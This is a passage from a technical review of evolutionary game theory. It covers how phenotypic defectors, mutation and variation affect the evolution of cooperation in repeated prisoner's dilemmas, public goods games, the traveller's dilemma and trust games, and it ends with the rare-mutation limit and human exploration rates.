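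Phenotypic defectors therefore stop being useful long before they make reciprocity unprofitable. Because they behave exactly like ALLD players, reciprocators outearn ALLD as long as the reciprocators' share of the population is above the invasion barrier. At c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, without mistakes, it stays above the barrier until about 74% of the population cannot cooperate, but by then fewer than one move in ten is cooperative.

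Whether the inability is permanent also matters. Forgiveness is wasted on a partner who will never cooperate. But if the partner recovers, two reciprocators may still be defecting against each other after the original reason has passed. If both use error-free GTFT, each then loses the equivalent of (1 − q)/q rounds of mutual cooperation, on average, before both cooperate again. That is 9 rounds at q = 0.1 and 99 at q = 0.01, while two strict TFT players never return to mutual cooperation. Temporary inability thus penalizes unconditional help without favouring complete strictness. This fits Sherratt and Roberts' suggestion that biologists should reconsider which cooperative strategies they expect to find in nature.

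### The same idea in indirect reciprocity

Phenotypic defectors had already appeared in work on indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have helped others. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 model, each player has an image score, which rises when the player helps someone and falls when the player refuses. A player with threshold k helps anyone whose score is at least k. Cooperation in this model is unstable because, when nearly everyone helps, players who ignore scores do as well as those who check them, and when they spread, defectors can return.

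*Evolution of cooperation between individuals* (Lotem, Fishman and Stone, 1999) added phenotypic defectors to Nowak and Sigmund's model. According to *A mechanism of Individualistic Indirect Reciprocity with internal and external dynamics* (2021), these players had a threshold of +7, which their offspring did not inherit. Scores in the model only went up to +5, so they never helped anyone.

Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, credits Lotem and colleagues, and his own study with Sherratt, with showing that such players may stabilize cooperation. He then tested the idea in new simulations with 10,000 players on 100 islands. Each act of help lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 2. Each player had one of four thresholds for helping, ranging from always to never, and an image score that depended only on its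 last move. In some runs, Roberts prevented 10% of the players in each generation from helping, whatever their strategy.

Without phenotypic defectors (players who cannot help), the population cycled between cooperation and defection, and players helped about 52% of the time on average. All four strategies were about equally common over the long run. When a tenth of the players were phenotypic defectors, cooperation stabilized at a moderately high level.

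But players who always helped remained common despite the phenotypic defectors, alongside players who helped anyone whose last move was not a defection. Image scoring gives unconditional helpers an advantage that they lack in direct reciprocity. A player who refuses to help a defector lowers its own score and may lose help from others, whereas a player who helps everybody keeps a good reputation. Phenotypic defectors make indiscriminate helpers lose more, but here they also create more occasions on which refusing to help harms the refuser.

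Roberts found one case in which phenotypic defectors clearly harmed cooperation. When players could look for a partner with a good score instead of accepting a random one, cooperation reached 96% without any phenotypic defectors. Making 10% of players unable to help reduced it to 81%, whereas losing a tenth of the helpers would by itself reduce it only to about 86%. Phenotypic defectors can only be useful where cooperation is otherwise unstable, and partner choice had already stabilized it.

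Not every kind of extra defection helps. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, showed that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players make errors. Cooperation can be stable under a different rule, called standing, which also takes into account the reputation of the person refused, so refusing a known defector does not harm a player's own reputation. One likely reason errors and phenotypic defectors have different effects is that errors damage the reputations of players who normally help, whereas a phenotypic defector's bad score correctly predicts that helping this player will bring nothing in return.

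### Defectors whom selection cannot remove

In the models with phenotypic defectors, the protection lasts because selection cannot remove these defectors. When reciprocators drive out ordinary ALLD players, they also remove the penalty for being too trusting. An inability to cooperate, however, is not part of a player's strategy, so it does not disappear when the players who have it earn little. In Roberts' simulations, their payoffs count towards the strategy they carry, but he fixes the share of phenotypic defectors at 10% in every generation. The modeller therefore sets the amount of this variation, just as Nowak and Sigmund chose which strategies were present at the start.

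Mutation can also replace the defectors that selection removes, but it adds players who help everyone as well, and the defectors it adds can pass on their strategy. Roberts' simulations included mutation at u = 0.01 throughout, and the cycles continued until he added phenotypic defectors or let players choose their partners. With four strategies, that rate turns only about 0.25% of the population into new unconditional defectors each generation, far less than the 10% he imposed directly. Much higher mutation rates might therefore have a different effect. Tkadlec and colleagues later examined both mutation and phenotypic variation in direct reciprocity.

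## Variation that makes cooperating the best reply (2004–2022)

Phenotypic defectors protect reciprocators in games where full cooperation is already an equilibrium. Variation can also produce cooperation in games where the only equilibrium is to defect from the start. John McNamara, Zoltan Barta and Alasdair Houston described such a case in 2004.

In their game, two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma up to a maximum number of rounds that both know, and the game ends as soon as either defects. The biologists were thinking of animals that can leave a bad partner. The payoffs are again those of Axelrod's tournaments: 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. A strategy is the number of rounds, n, that a player cooperates before defecting.

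If a partner will cooperate for 10 rounds, the best reply is to cooperate for 9 and defect in the tenth, which earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Cooperating for 10 rounds earns 31, and cooperating for longer earns 30. If everyone cooperates for the same number of rounds, n, the best reply is to cooperate for n − 1, so cooperation unravels back to the first round, as it does in other repeated dilemmas with a known last round. Each player then gets 1, and anyone who opens with cooperation gets 0, so immediate defection is evolutionarily stable.

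The argument assumes that everyone has the same n. Suppose instead that a third of the population cooperates for 8 rounds, a third for 10 and a third for 12. The mean is still 10, but the payoffs change as follows.

| Rounds a player cooperates | Partner with n = 8 | Partner with n = 10 | Partner with n = 12 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26.0 |
| 9 | 24 | 32 | 32 | 29.3 |
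| 11 | 24 | 30 | 38 | 30.7 |

The best reply is 11, which is above the mean. A player who cooperates for n + 1 rounds instead of n loses 1 point if the partner would defect in either of the two rounds after round n, and gains 3 points if the partner would cooperate in both. Partners who would have defected earlier make no difference, because the game with them is already over. The extra round of cooperation therefore raises the player's expected score if more than a quarter of the partners who are still playing would cooperate in both rounds. The last possible round is an exception, since defecting there is always better. In a uniform population this share drops from everyone to nobody just before the shared n, but in a varied one it declines gradually. McNamara, Barta and Houston found the same effect with bell-shaped distributions around a mean of 10 in games of up to 20 rounds. The best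 reply rises as the spread widens.

A few cooperators can be enough if they cooperate for a long time. Suppose a share y of the population would cooperate for more than k rounds, while everyone else defects at once. A player who cooperates for k rounds earns y(3k + 5) on average, and a player who defects at once earns 1 + 4y. Cooperating is better when

$$y>\frac{1}{3k+1}.$$

This means 25% of the population for k = 1 but only 4% for k = 8. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a related effect that economists found in 1982. In a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can have good reason to cooperate if their partner might not be fully rational, provided the game is long enough or such partners are likely enough.

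### A threshold in the mutation rate

In models of that kind, the modeller usually decides how many unconditional cooperators there are. McNamara, Barta and Houston wanted the variation to arise through evolution. They simulated an infinite population in which a player's number of offspring equals its total payoff plus a constant K, the background fitness from outside the game. Each offspring inherits its parent's n with probability 1 − u, and otherwise cooperates for one round more or one round fewer, with equal probability.

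When the population started out always defecting immediately, the level of cooperation changed abruptly at a critical value of u. Below that value there was almost no cooperation beyond what mutation produced, while above it players cooperated for most of the game. Other starting populations gave the same result. In the cooperative state, the best reply was still higher than the mean, but cooperation rose no further because mutations near the maximum mostly reduce n.

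The critical mutation rate was lower when K was larger, because the game then contributes less to a player's success. Selection therefore removes unusual strategies more slowly, and the same amount of mutation maintains more variation. The maximum number of rounds hardly mattered as long as it was above two. This fits the rule above, since the value of one more round depends only on what partners will do in the next two. Non-inherited differences in behaviour had similar effects to mutation, and the conclusions also held for other payoffs.

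McNamara, Barta and Houston also gave a simpler model that one can solve exactly. Each player has a cooperativeness x, which can be any number. A player with cooperativeness x who meets a partner with cooperativeness y gets

$$w(x,y)=\exp\!\left[\,ay-\tfrac12\,(y-1-x)^2\right].$$

The second term makes it best to be exactly one unit less cooperative than the partner. The first makes a cooperative partner valuable, and a sets how valuable. Suppose cooperativeness is normally distributed in the population, with mean m and variance σ². The factor e<sup>ay</sup> gives more weight to encounters with cooperative partners, which has the same effect on the best reply as moving the mean from m to m + aσ². Average fitness is then proportional to

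$$\exp\!\left[-\frac{(x+1-m-a\sigma^2)^2}{2(\sigma^2+1)}\right],$$

so the best cooperativeness is

$$x^*=m-1+a\sigma^2.$$

Without variation, it is best to be one unit below everyone else. If σ² exceeds 1/a, it is best to be above the mean.

How large σ² becomes depends on mutation. Let offspring differ from their parents by a random amount with variance τ². Selection shifts the mean part of the way towards x* and narrows the distribution, while mutation widens it again. From one generation to the next,

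$$m_{t+1}=m_t+v_t(a\sigma_t^2-1),\qquad \sigma_{t+1}^2=\tau^2+v_t(\sigma_t^2+1),\qquad v_t=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2+1}.$$

The variance settles where σ⁴ = τ²(2σ² + 1). Putting σ² = 1/a into this equation gives the critical amount of mutation. Cooperativeness rises if

$$\tau^2>\frac{1}{a(a+2)}.$$

For a = 1, the threshold is one third. With τ² = 0.2, the population variance settles at about 0.69 and mean cooperativeness falls by about 0.09 per generation. With τ² = 0.5, the variance settles at about 1.37 and the mean rises by about 0.13 per generation. The rise or fall continues indefinitely because x has no limits in this model. When cooperative partners are less valuable, the threshold is higher, at about 4.8 for a = 0.1.

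### Variation without neutral drift

McNamara, Barta and Houston distinguished their result from the work of Crowley and Sargent and of Sherratt and Roberts. In those models, a few defectors help by stopping reciprocators from drifting towards unconditional cooperation. The game that ends at the first defection has no tie in payoffs that would allow such drift. When everyone defects immediately, every other strategy earns strictly less, so variation has to change which strategy earns the most.

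Tkadlec and colleagues make the same distinction when comparing their results with this work. Full cooperation is generally unstable in these games, and mutation supplies partners who give cooperators a payoff advantage. Cooperation therefore depends on continuing mutation. If mutation stopped and the population became uniform, cooperation would unravel round by round, whereas players in a uniform GTFT population have no incentive to change.

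Lindgren and Verendel (2013), in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, observed this unravelling in a similar game. Their players also planned to cooperate up to a certain round, but the game continued after a defection, with both players defecting until the end. In one ten-round example, they started with players willing to cooperate throughout. Players who defected in the last round took over first, then players who defected a round earlier, and eventually players who defected from the start. At a mutation rate of about 0.0002, cooperation never returned. At a higher rate, cooperative strategies accumulated until cooperating was advantageous again, and the population went through repeated cycles. Lindgren and Verendel proved that with these strategies, a population almost entirely of immediate defectors is stable whenever the mutation rate is low enough.

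They then added "followers", which defect in the first round but switch to cooperation if the partner cooperated in that round, and "convincers", which cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the partner does. Among defectors, a follower earns exactly what a defector earns, so selection does not remove followers and mutation can make them common. Convincers then succeed, much as the strategy that cooperates twice did in García and van Veelen's path out of defection. In games with a low reward for defecting, adding followers removed the mutation threshold. Cooperation kept returning even at the smallest mutation rates studied, but it became rare as the mutation rate fell, occupying a smaller and smaller part of each cycle.

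### Punishers and high claims

Two later studies found that frequent mutation can also favour cooperation in games that people play only once. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) studied a public goods game, in which each member of a group can pay into a common fund. In their example, groups of five come from a population of 100. Each contributor pays 1, and the fund is tripled and split equally among all five members, so contributors get back 0.6 of their own payment and lose 0.4 on balance. Cooperators contribute and defectors do not. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 for each defector in the group to impose a fine of 1 on that defector.

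Players always copied a role model who earned more. When mutation was rare, defectors won. Punishers can resist defectors, but when there is nobody to punish, cooperators earn the same as punishers and can replace them by drift. Defectors then take over. At a mutation rate of about 0.2, the population had two stable states, one mostly of defectors and the other mostly of cooperators. At a rate of 0.5, it had only one, in which cooperators were the most common strategy.

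Mutation keeps each of the three types at a share of at least u/3. At u = 0.5, at least a sixth of the population are punishers, so a defector can expect fines of at least 0.67 from the other four group members. That is more than the 0.4 saved by not contributing. Cooperators do best, because they avoid the fines and leave the cost of punishing to others.

Phenotypic defectors keep reciprocators from being replaced, but a steady supply of defectors has almost the opposite effect on punishers. It makes punishers earn less than cooperators, so cooperators replace them faster. Cooperation survives because mutation keeps supplying punishers.

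Selection accounts for only part of the cooperation. Two of the three types contribute, so completely random choice would make two thirds of players contribute. At u = 0.5, the copying rule in a large population leads to about 58% cooperators, 24% punishers and 18% defectors, so 82% contribute, about 15 percentage points more than under random choice. Traulsen and colleagues justify such high mutation rates for human behaviour by noting that about 20% of people contribute in experiments without punishment, where defecting always earns more. But those people may have reasons to contribute other than trying out a strategy at random. The pattern of mutation also matters. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) found less cooperation in a public goods game with punishment when some strategies could not mutate directly into others.

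The economist Kaushik Basu introduced the other game, the traveller's dilemma, in 1994. Two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower of the two claims, but if the claims differ, the player who claimed less also gets a bonus R and the other loses R. With R = 2, the best reply to a claim of 100 is 99, which earns 101. The best reply to 99 is 98, and so on until both players claim 2, which is the only equilibrium.

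*Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma* (Ramírez, Smerlak and colleagues, 2022) explains the role of variation by comparing pairs of claims. Two neighbouring claims, such as 99 and 100, form a prisoner's dilemma in which the lower claim always earns more. Two distant claims, such as 2 and 100, form a coordination game in which the better reply is to match the partner's claim. A population with nearly identical claims faces only the prisoner's dilemma, and its claims fall. Players in a varied population sometimes meet partners whose claims are much higher than the lowest ones, which can make a high claim worthwhile.

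The gain from a slightly higher claim follows the same pattern as the gain from an extra round of cooperation. With a bonus of R = 2, a player who raises a claim by 1 loses 2 if the partner's claim equals the original one, loses 1 if it is one higher, and gains 1 if it is higher still. If all 99 claims were equally common, the best replies would be 96 and 97. For other bonuses, they would be 100 − 2R and the number above it, which gives 60 and 61 for a bonus of 20.

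In an infinite population without mutation, only the lowest claim survived. When R was 2 and players switched to another claim at random with probability 0.7, the most common claim was 96. That mutation rate is extreme, and most players in such a population make a claim other than 96. So much variation is probably necessary because each step up gains only 1 point and risks 1 or 2, whereas an extra round in McNamara, Barta and Houston's game gains 3 and risks 1.

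Ramírez and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players in which a mutation could change a claim only by a limited amount. High claims took over when mutations were both frequent and large. Stronger selection favoured low claims because it removed the variety that high claims depend on.

They then separated the strength of selection from the amount of variety. In this version, each of two players occasionally considered a claim drawn at random from the whole range and tended to adopt it if it would have earned more against the partner's current claim. When R was small, strong selection now led to high claims because it no longer reduced the range of alternatives. In experiments, people also make high claims when R is small and lower ones when it is large. This match is encouraging, but it doesn't show that variation causes people's high claims.

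### What variation needs from the game

Neither kind of variety helps in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Without punishers, defectors dominated the public goods game at every mutation rate. Ramírez and colleagues point out that two players using the same learning rule in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma end up defecting when selection is strong. In both games, a defector benefits more from a cooperative partner than a cooperator does.

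Variation can make cooperation the best reply only if a player gains more from some partners by cooperating than by defecting. In the game that ends at the first defection, the gain comes from further rounds with the same partner. Someone who has cooperated for several rounds is more likely to cooperate in the next one than a randomly chosen player, so it makes sense to keep cooperating with them. When McNamara, Barta and Houston had players meet a new partner in every round, cooperation did not evolve. In the public goods game, the gain comes from punishers, who reduce what defectors receive. In the traveller's dilemma, raising a claim directly increases what a player receives if the partner's claim is still higher.

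The gain must also be large compared with the risk. In the general form of the game that ends at the first defection, let R be the payoff from mutual cooperation, P the payoff from mutual defection and S the payoff to a lone cooperator. Starting among immediate defectors, a player who cooperates for k rounds loses P − S with each defector and gains kR with each partner who cooperates for longer. The necessary share of such partners is therefore

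$$\frac{P-S}{kR+P-S}.$$

With the payoffs above, this is again 1/(3k + 1). The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If mutual cooperation earned 0.3 instead of 3, the share for k = 8 would rise from 4% to 29%, though those payoffs would no longer describe a prisoner's dilemma.

### Choosing and checking partners

The players described so far could not choose their partners and knew nothing about a partner's past. McNamara and Leimar (2010), in *Variation and the response to variation as a basis for successful cooperation*, argue that variation makes both choice and knowledge valuable, and so favours cooperation indirectly. If some partners are better than others, a player can benefit from leaving a bad one, and uncooperative players then suffer from being rejected. Players can also benefit from watching how others behave, which gives everyone a reason to maintain a good reputation.

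In *The coevolution of choosiness and cooperation*, McNamara, Barta and colleagues (2008) simulated partner choice. Each player had a fixed level of cooperativeness and demanded a minimum level from its partner. A player left if its partner fell short, but finding another reduced the player's payoff. According to the University of Bristol's *Why it pays to be choosy*, leaving is worthwhile only if better partners exist and there is enough time to benefit from finding one. When both conditions held, choosiness and cooperation could rise together in a population that began without cooperation. The level they reached depended strongly on the amount of variation that mutation maintained.

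Choosing cooperative partners tends to remove the variation that makes choosing useful. In *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms*, Foster and Kokko (2006) modelled a host species that could direct its help towards the more cooperative members of a symbiont species, as some plants do with the bacteria in their roots. Choosing in itself lowered a host's fitness. At first, selection favoured both choosy hosts and cooperative symbionts. But once the uncooperative symbionts were gone, choosing brought no benefit, so selection favoured hosts that didn't choose. Cooperation then collapsed, first among the symbionts and then among the hosts.

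Foster and Kokko prevented the collapse by letting new symbionts, many of them less cooperative, arrive from outside in each generation. When the newcomers made up one in 100,000 of the population, cooperation still collapsed. At one in 10,000 it rose and fell in cycles, and at one in 100 it was stable. Cooperation also lasted when a tenth of the symbionts at each level of cooperation mutated to the next lower level in every generation. Adding variation among the hosts was much less effective. These results required some cooperation and choosiness at the start, so the model better explains how cheats can preserve a partnership than how one begins.

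McNamara, Stephens and colleagues (2008), in *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness*, examined the value of checking a partner's record. In their game, a first player decides whether to trust a second. If the first player declines, both get a payoff s. Otherwise the second player can cooperate, which gives both a larger payoff r, or defect, which gives the second player 1 and the first nothing. Trust fails when the first player knows nothing about the second, because the second player gets more by defecting. McNamara and colleagues therefore let first players give up some payoff to observe some of the second player's past decisions.

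Suppose the fee lets the first player see one of the second player's past decisions, and the first player trusts only if that decision was cooperative. Let V be the variance, across the population, in the probability that a second player cooperates. This strategy can do better than both always trusting and never trusting only if rV exceeds the fee. If everyone is equally trustworthy, V is zero and even a small fee is wasted.

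At low mutation rates, checking on second players was not worthwhile, and the most common kind of second player always defected. At higher rates, second players varied enough to make checking worthwhile, which favoured more trustworthy players. When first players could observe two or more decisions, selection could divide the second players into some who never cooperated and others who usually did. The untrustworthy players gained from first players who trusted without checking, and the more trustworthy players gained from those who checked. Both groups could do equally well, so the variation that made checking worthwhile no longer depended on mutation alone.

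## What happens when populations are almost always uniform (2004–2016)

While a few theorists were studying what variation adds, most modellers of direct reciprocity assumed that mutation is so rare that each mutant takes over or dies out before the next one appears. In this rare-mutation limit, everyone uses the same strategy nearly all the time, and at most two strategies compete at once. Reciprocity looked much weaker under this assumption than the equilibrium analysis suggests.

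### From millions of states to a handful

The state of a population is the number of players using each strategy. A population of 100 players has 5,151 possible states with three strategies, and about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> with the sixteen deterministic memory-1 strategies. Finding how often each state occurs in the long run means solving one equation per state. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) gives a small example with two populations of 20 players and four strategies each, which already requires about three million equations.

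In 2004, Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg worked out when selection helps a lone reciprocator take over a finite population of defectors. They compared its fixation probability with that of a neutral mutant, which is 1/N. In a large population under weak selection, the reciprocator does better than 1/N if its invasion barrier is below one third. GTFT with q = 0.1 meets this condition at c = 0.7, where its barrier is about 26%. But under stronger selection, with β = 10 and N = 100, the same GTFT player takes over only once in about 225,000 attempts.

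The second result concerns many such attempts. Without mutation, nobody can adopt a strategy that has gone out of use, so a uniform population stays uniform. Rare mutations move it from one uniform state to another. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) proved in *Imitation processes with small mutations* that these moves are enough to determine the long-run behaviour. With K strategies, the calculation needs only a K × K table, in which the entry for moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the chance that mutation produces a j player multiplied by the chance that a lone j player takes over. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, extended the proof to a wider class of imitation processes.

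If mutation produces two strategies A and B equally often, the population spends a share of its time at A equal to

$$f_A=\frac{\rho_{B\to A}}{\rho_{A\to B}+\rho_{B\to A}},$$

where ρ<sub>B→A</sub> is the probability that a lone A player takes over a population of B players. With more strategies, the principle is the same: the population spends most of its time in the states that are hardest to leave.

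Traulsen and Hauert illustrate this with a public goods game in which players can decline to join and get a small fixed payoff instead. Players who decline are called loners. Under strong selection, a single defector always takes over a population of cooperators, and a single loner always takes over a population of defectors. A single cooperator among loners has nobody to play with, so it earns the same as they do and is as likely to disappear as to be joined by a second cooperator. Two cooperators earn more than the loners and take over. A population of loners therefore lasts twice as long as one of cooperators or defectors, so the population consists of loners 50% of the time, cooperators 25% and defectors 25%.

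Adding punishers makes cooperation common, because punishers can also invade a population of loners, and other strategies replace them only slowly, through drift. When everyone must play, as in the game with punishers described earlier, punishers are replaced just as slowly, but the population has no easy way out of defection and ends up defecting.

According to Tkadlec and colleagues, the method became standard partly because its simulations run many orders of magnitude faster than ordinary ones. Its results are also easier to interpret, because the uniform populations that last are often close to Nash equilibria.

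### Defectors, reciprocators and unconditional cooperators take turns

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied ALLD, ALLC and TFT in finite populations with mutation. The population cycled from ALLD to TFT to ALLC and back to ALLD, even though ALLD is the only strict equilibrium, meaning the only strategy that earns more against itself than any other strategy earns against it.

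The fixation probabilities show how long each stage lasts. As an example, suppose the reciprocator is GTFT with q = 0.1, again with c = 0.7, N = 100 and β = 10. At u = 0.0001, a mutation occurs about once every hundred generations and is equally likely to produce each of the three strategies.

- A population of ALLD lasts about 68 million generations, because GTFT so rarely takes over.
- A population of GTFT lasts about 30,000 generations, because one in a hundred ALLC mutants drifts to fixation.
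- A population of ALLC lasts about 300 generations, since almost any defector takes over.

Cooperators hold the population less than 0.05% of the time. Yet Imhof and colleagues found that the time average of their cycles can be entirely concentrated on TFT. The two results are compatible because the length of the game matters so much. As noted earlier, 1 − δ plays the same part for error-free TFT as q does for GTFT, so the example above also describes TFT in games of ten rounds. In games of a hundred rounds, TFT faces a much lower invasion barrier and can easily take over. The share of time that the population spends at TFT is then:

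| Population size | Games of 10 rounds (q = 0.1) | Games of 100 rounds (q = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 89% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 91% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 2% |

The high figures in the right-hand column depend on players never making mistakes. Even without mistakes, TFT is no longer prevalent once the population is large enough.

The cycle can also occur in an infinite population. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, added mutation to the standard equations for an infinite population, in which ALLD otherwise dominates. Several patterns of mutation produced cycles among the same three strategies.

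### Two limit theorems

Tkadlec and colleagues later proved what the rare-mutation limit implies for large populations. Their first theorem covers ALLD and GTFT alone. With b = 1, as N grows, the cooperation rate tends to 1 if

$$q<\frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

and to 0 if q is above this value. The second theorem adds ALLC. The cooperation rate then tends to 0 for every c and q strictly between 0 and 1.

At c = 0.7 the threshold is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.176. A population choosing between ALLD and GTFT with q = 0.1 therefore ends up cooperating nearly all the time, but the population ends up defecting nearly all the time if ALLC is also available.

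The proof compares how fast the fixation probabilities shrink as the population grows. A lone GTFT player among defectors starts out earning qc less than they do. As GTFT spreads, the gap narrows in a straight line and closes at the invasion barrier. The logarithm of the fixation probability is roughly −β times the sum of these gaps, which is the area of a triangle. Its height is qc and its base is N times the barrier, so

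$$\rho_{\text{ALLD}\to\text{GTFT}}\approx\exp\!\left[-\beta N\,\frac{(qc)^2}{2(1-q)(1-c)}\right].$$

A lone defector among GTFT players faces a similar triangle. It starts 1 − c − q behind, and catches up only when GTFT has fallen to the barrier, so

$$\rho_{\text{GTFT}\to\text{ALLD}}\approx\exp\!\left[-\beta N\,\frac{(1-c-q)^2}{2(1-q)(1-c)}\right].$$

Both probabilities are exponentially small, but in a large population a modest difference between the exponents makes one of them far smaller than the other. GTFT wins if qc is less than 1 − c − q, which gives the threshold in the theorem. This is the same as requiring GTFT's invasion barrier to be below 50%. At q = 0.2 and c = 0.7, GTFT is still an equilibrium, but its barrier is 58%, so the population defects.

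With ALLC included, there are six possible replacements. For c = 0.7 and q = 0.1, their probabilities in a large population are approximately:

| Residents | Lone mutant | Chance that the mutant takes over |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | GTFT | e<sup>−0.009βN</sup> |
| ALLD | ALLC | e<sup>−0.7βN</sup> |
| GTFT | ALLD | e<sup>−0.074βN</sup> |
| GTFT | ALLC | 1/N |
| ALLC | GTFT | 1/N |
| ALLC | ALLD | close to 1 at β = 10 |

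A population can move from GTFT to ALLC and then to ALLD without any exponentially unlikely step, but both ways out of ALLD begin with such a step. As N grows, the number of attempts needed to leave GTFT rises in proportion to N, while the number needed to leave ALLD rises exponentially. The share of time spent at ALLD therefore tends to 1.

The theorem describes the limit of very large populations, and the table for TFT shows that even a population of 1,000 can be far from that limit. At q = 0.01, reciprocators still dominate a population of that size about nine tenths of the time.

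Tkadlec and colleagues also replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD. Although mutation then produced defectors twice as often as GTFT players, at c = 0.7 and q = 0.1 the population cooperated almost all the time when mutation was rare. In this limit, introducing unconditional cooperators harms cooperation far more than introducing extra defectors does.

Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2009) showed in *Strategy Abundance in 2×2 Games for Arbitrary Mutation Rates* that, for a wide class of processes with only two strategies, the mutation rate does not affect which strategy is more common. For ALLD and GTFT in a large population, their condition for one strategy to be more common than the other is again the threshold above. A model therefore needs at least three strategies for a higher mutation rate to turn a mostly defecting population into a mostly cooperating one.

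### Larger sets of strategies

Three strategies are a small set, and a reciprocator with a fixed q can't gradually become more forgiving. Lorens Imhof and Martin Nowak removed these restrictions in 2010 by applying the method to reactive strategies in general. Their simulation tracks a single resident strategy. It draws a mutant at random and calculates the probability that the mutant would take over. The mutant then replaces the resident with that probability. Repeating this many times gives the share of time that the population spends in each part of the strategy space.

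Imhof and Nowak also excluded individual strategies to see how much each mattered. They found that TFT is only a weak catalyst for cooperation, whereas ALLC is a strong catalyst for defection. This agrees with the three-strategy model, except that the drift towards dangerous generosity can now happen in many steps as well as in one.

In *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, Baek and colleagues compared reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's last move, with memory-1 strategies, which also take account of the player's own. They also compared deterministic strategies with stochastic ones. They concluded that more memory usually helps cooperation to evolve, while randomness in the strategies can sometimes hinder it. Even so, one round of memory supports much cooperation only if b/c is greater than about 2. Tkadlec and colleagues cite Baek's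 study and two from 2013 for this threshold, and add that reactive strategies need an even higher ratio. Their own simulations of the rare-mutation limit, with both kinds of strategy, likewise produced no substantial cooperation when b/c was below 2.

Win-stay lose-shift helps explain why the limit lies near 2. Unlike GTFT, it does not tie with ALLC once players make mistakes. After mistakenly defecting against ALLC, a win-stay lose-shift player receives b and keeps defecting until the next mistake. When mistakes are rare, it cooperates with ALLC only about half the time. An ALLC player in a win-stay lose-shift population therefore earns about b/2 − c instead of b − c, and selection removes it. This prevents the spread of ALLC that undermines GTFT. But win-stay lose-shift resists ALLD only if b > 2c, so it does not offer this protection at lower benefit-to-cost ratios.

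Longer memory can lower the required ratio. Suppose players respond to a defection with k rounds of mutual defection and then resume cooperation. Defecting once earns b over k + 1 rounds, while cooperating throughout earns (k + 1)(b − c). Cooperation is better if

$$\frac{b}{c}>\frac{k+1}{k}.$$

One round of punishment gives the ratio of 2, and five rounds give 1.2. At c = 0.7 and b = 1, three rounds are enough. But these are equilibrium conditions, and Tkadlec and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether evolution would find such strategies. Three rounds of memory already allow 2<sup>64</sup> deterministic strategies, too many to search systematically.

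Under the rare-mutation assumption, cooperation with b/c between 1 and 2 seemed to require players with better memories. When Tkadlec and colleagues later simulated more frequent mutation, players could cooperate in this range without better memories.

### How rare mutation has to be

The method is exact only as u approaches zero. Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, worked out how small u must be for the method to be accurate. For two strategies, they compared the true long-run distribution of population states with the one the method gives. They measured the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, which ranges from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they don't overlap.

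The answer depends on whether selection can hold the two strategies together. If it can't, a mutation rate well below

$$\frac{1}{N\ln N}$$

is sufficient. The reason is that a contest takes at most on the order of N ln N revisions to resolve, so mutants must arrive less often than that. For 100 players, the expression is about 0.002. If the strategies coexist stably, each does better when it is rare, and a contest can last an exponentially long time. The mutation rate must then be below the order of e<sup>−N</sup>/√N, which is about 10<sup>−45</sup> for 100 players.

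None of the pairs among ALLD, GTFT and ALLC coexists stably, so the milder bound applies to each of them. It gives only an order of magnitude, though. For two strategies that always earn the same, as GTFT and ALLC do without defectors, Wu and colleagues' formulas put the share of time in which the population is mixed at about

$$2uN\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\cdots+\tfrac1{N-1}\right),$$

if u is small and a mutating player always switches to the other strategy. With 100 players, this is already about 10% at u = 0.0001, a twentieth of the nominal bound. The slow drift from GTFT to ALLC is thus one of the first things that the method gets wrong as u rises, because a defector can easily appear before the drift is over.

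Wu and colleagues did not prove a bound for three or more strategies, but they expected the milder bound to hold as long as no mixture of strategies is stable. *Stochastic Evolutionary Dynamics of Trust Games with Asymmetric Parameters* (2020) shows how modellers use this bound. It uses the rare-mutation calculation for mutation rates below the bound and simulations of individual players for rates above it.

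### How often people try something at random

Whether the limit is realistic depends on how often real individuals explore. Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, tried to measure this in people. They recruited 400 first-semester biology students in Kiel, Cologne and Bonn and divided them into 25 groups of 16. Each group filled a virtual 4 × 4 grid whose edges joined up, so everyone had four neighbours. In each of 25 rounds, students made a single choice to cooperate or defect, which applied to all four neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 and mutual defection €0.10, while a lone defector got €0.40 and the partner nothing. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same, and in the other ten they changed every round. After each round, students saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

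To separate exploration from imitation, Traulsen and colleagues looked at cases in which a student and all four neighbours had made the same choice, so the student had no alternative to copy. Students switched to defection in 28% of the 45 cases where all five had cooperated, and to cooperation in 25% of the 1,400 cases where all five had defected. The second estimate is much more reliable because of its larger sample.

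A second estimate covers all the decisions in the groups with fixed neighbours. In the first rounds, 38% of choices did not fit the rule of copying the most successful person in view. This share fell by about 4% of its value each round, which brings it to around 15% by the end. So exploration declined with experience, whereas most models keep the exploration rate u constant, as *Stable leaders pave the way for cooperation under time-dependent exploration rates* notes.

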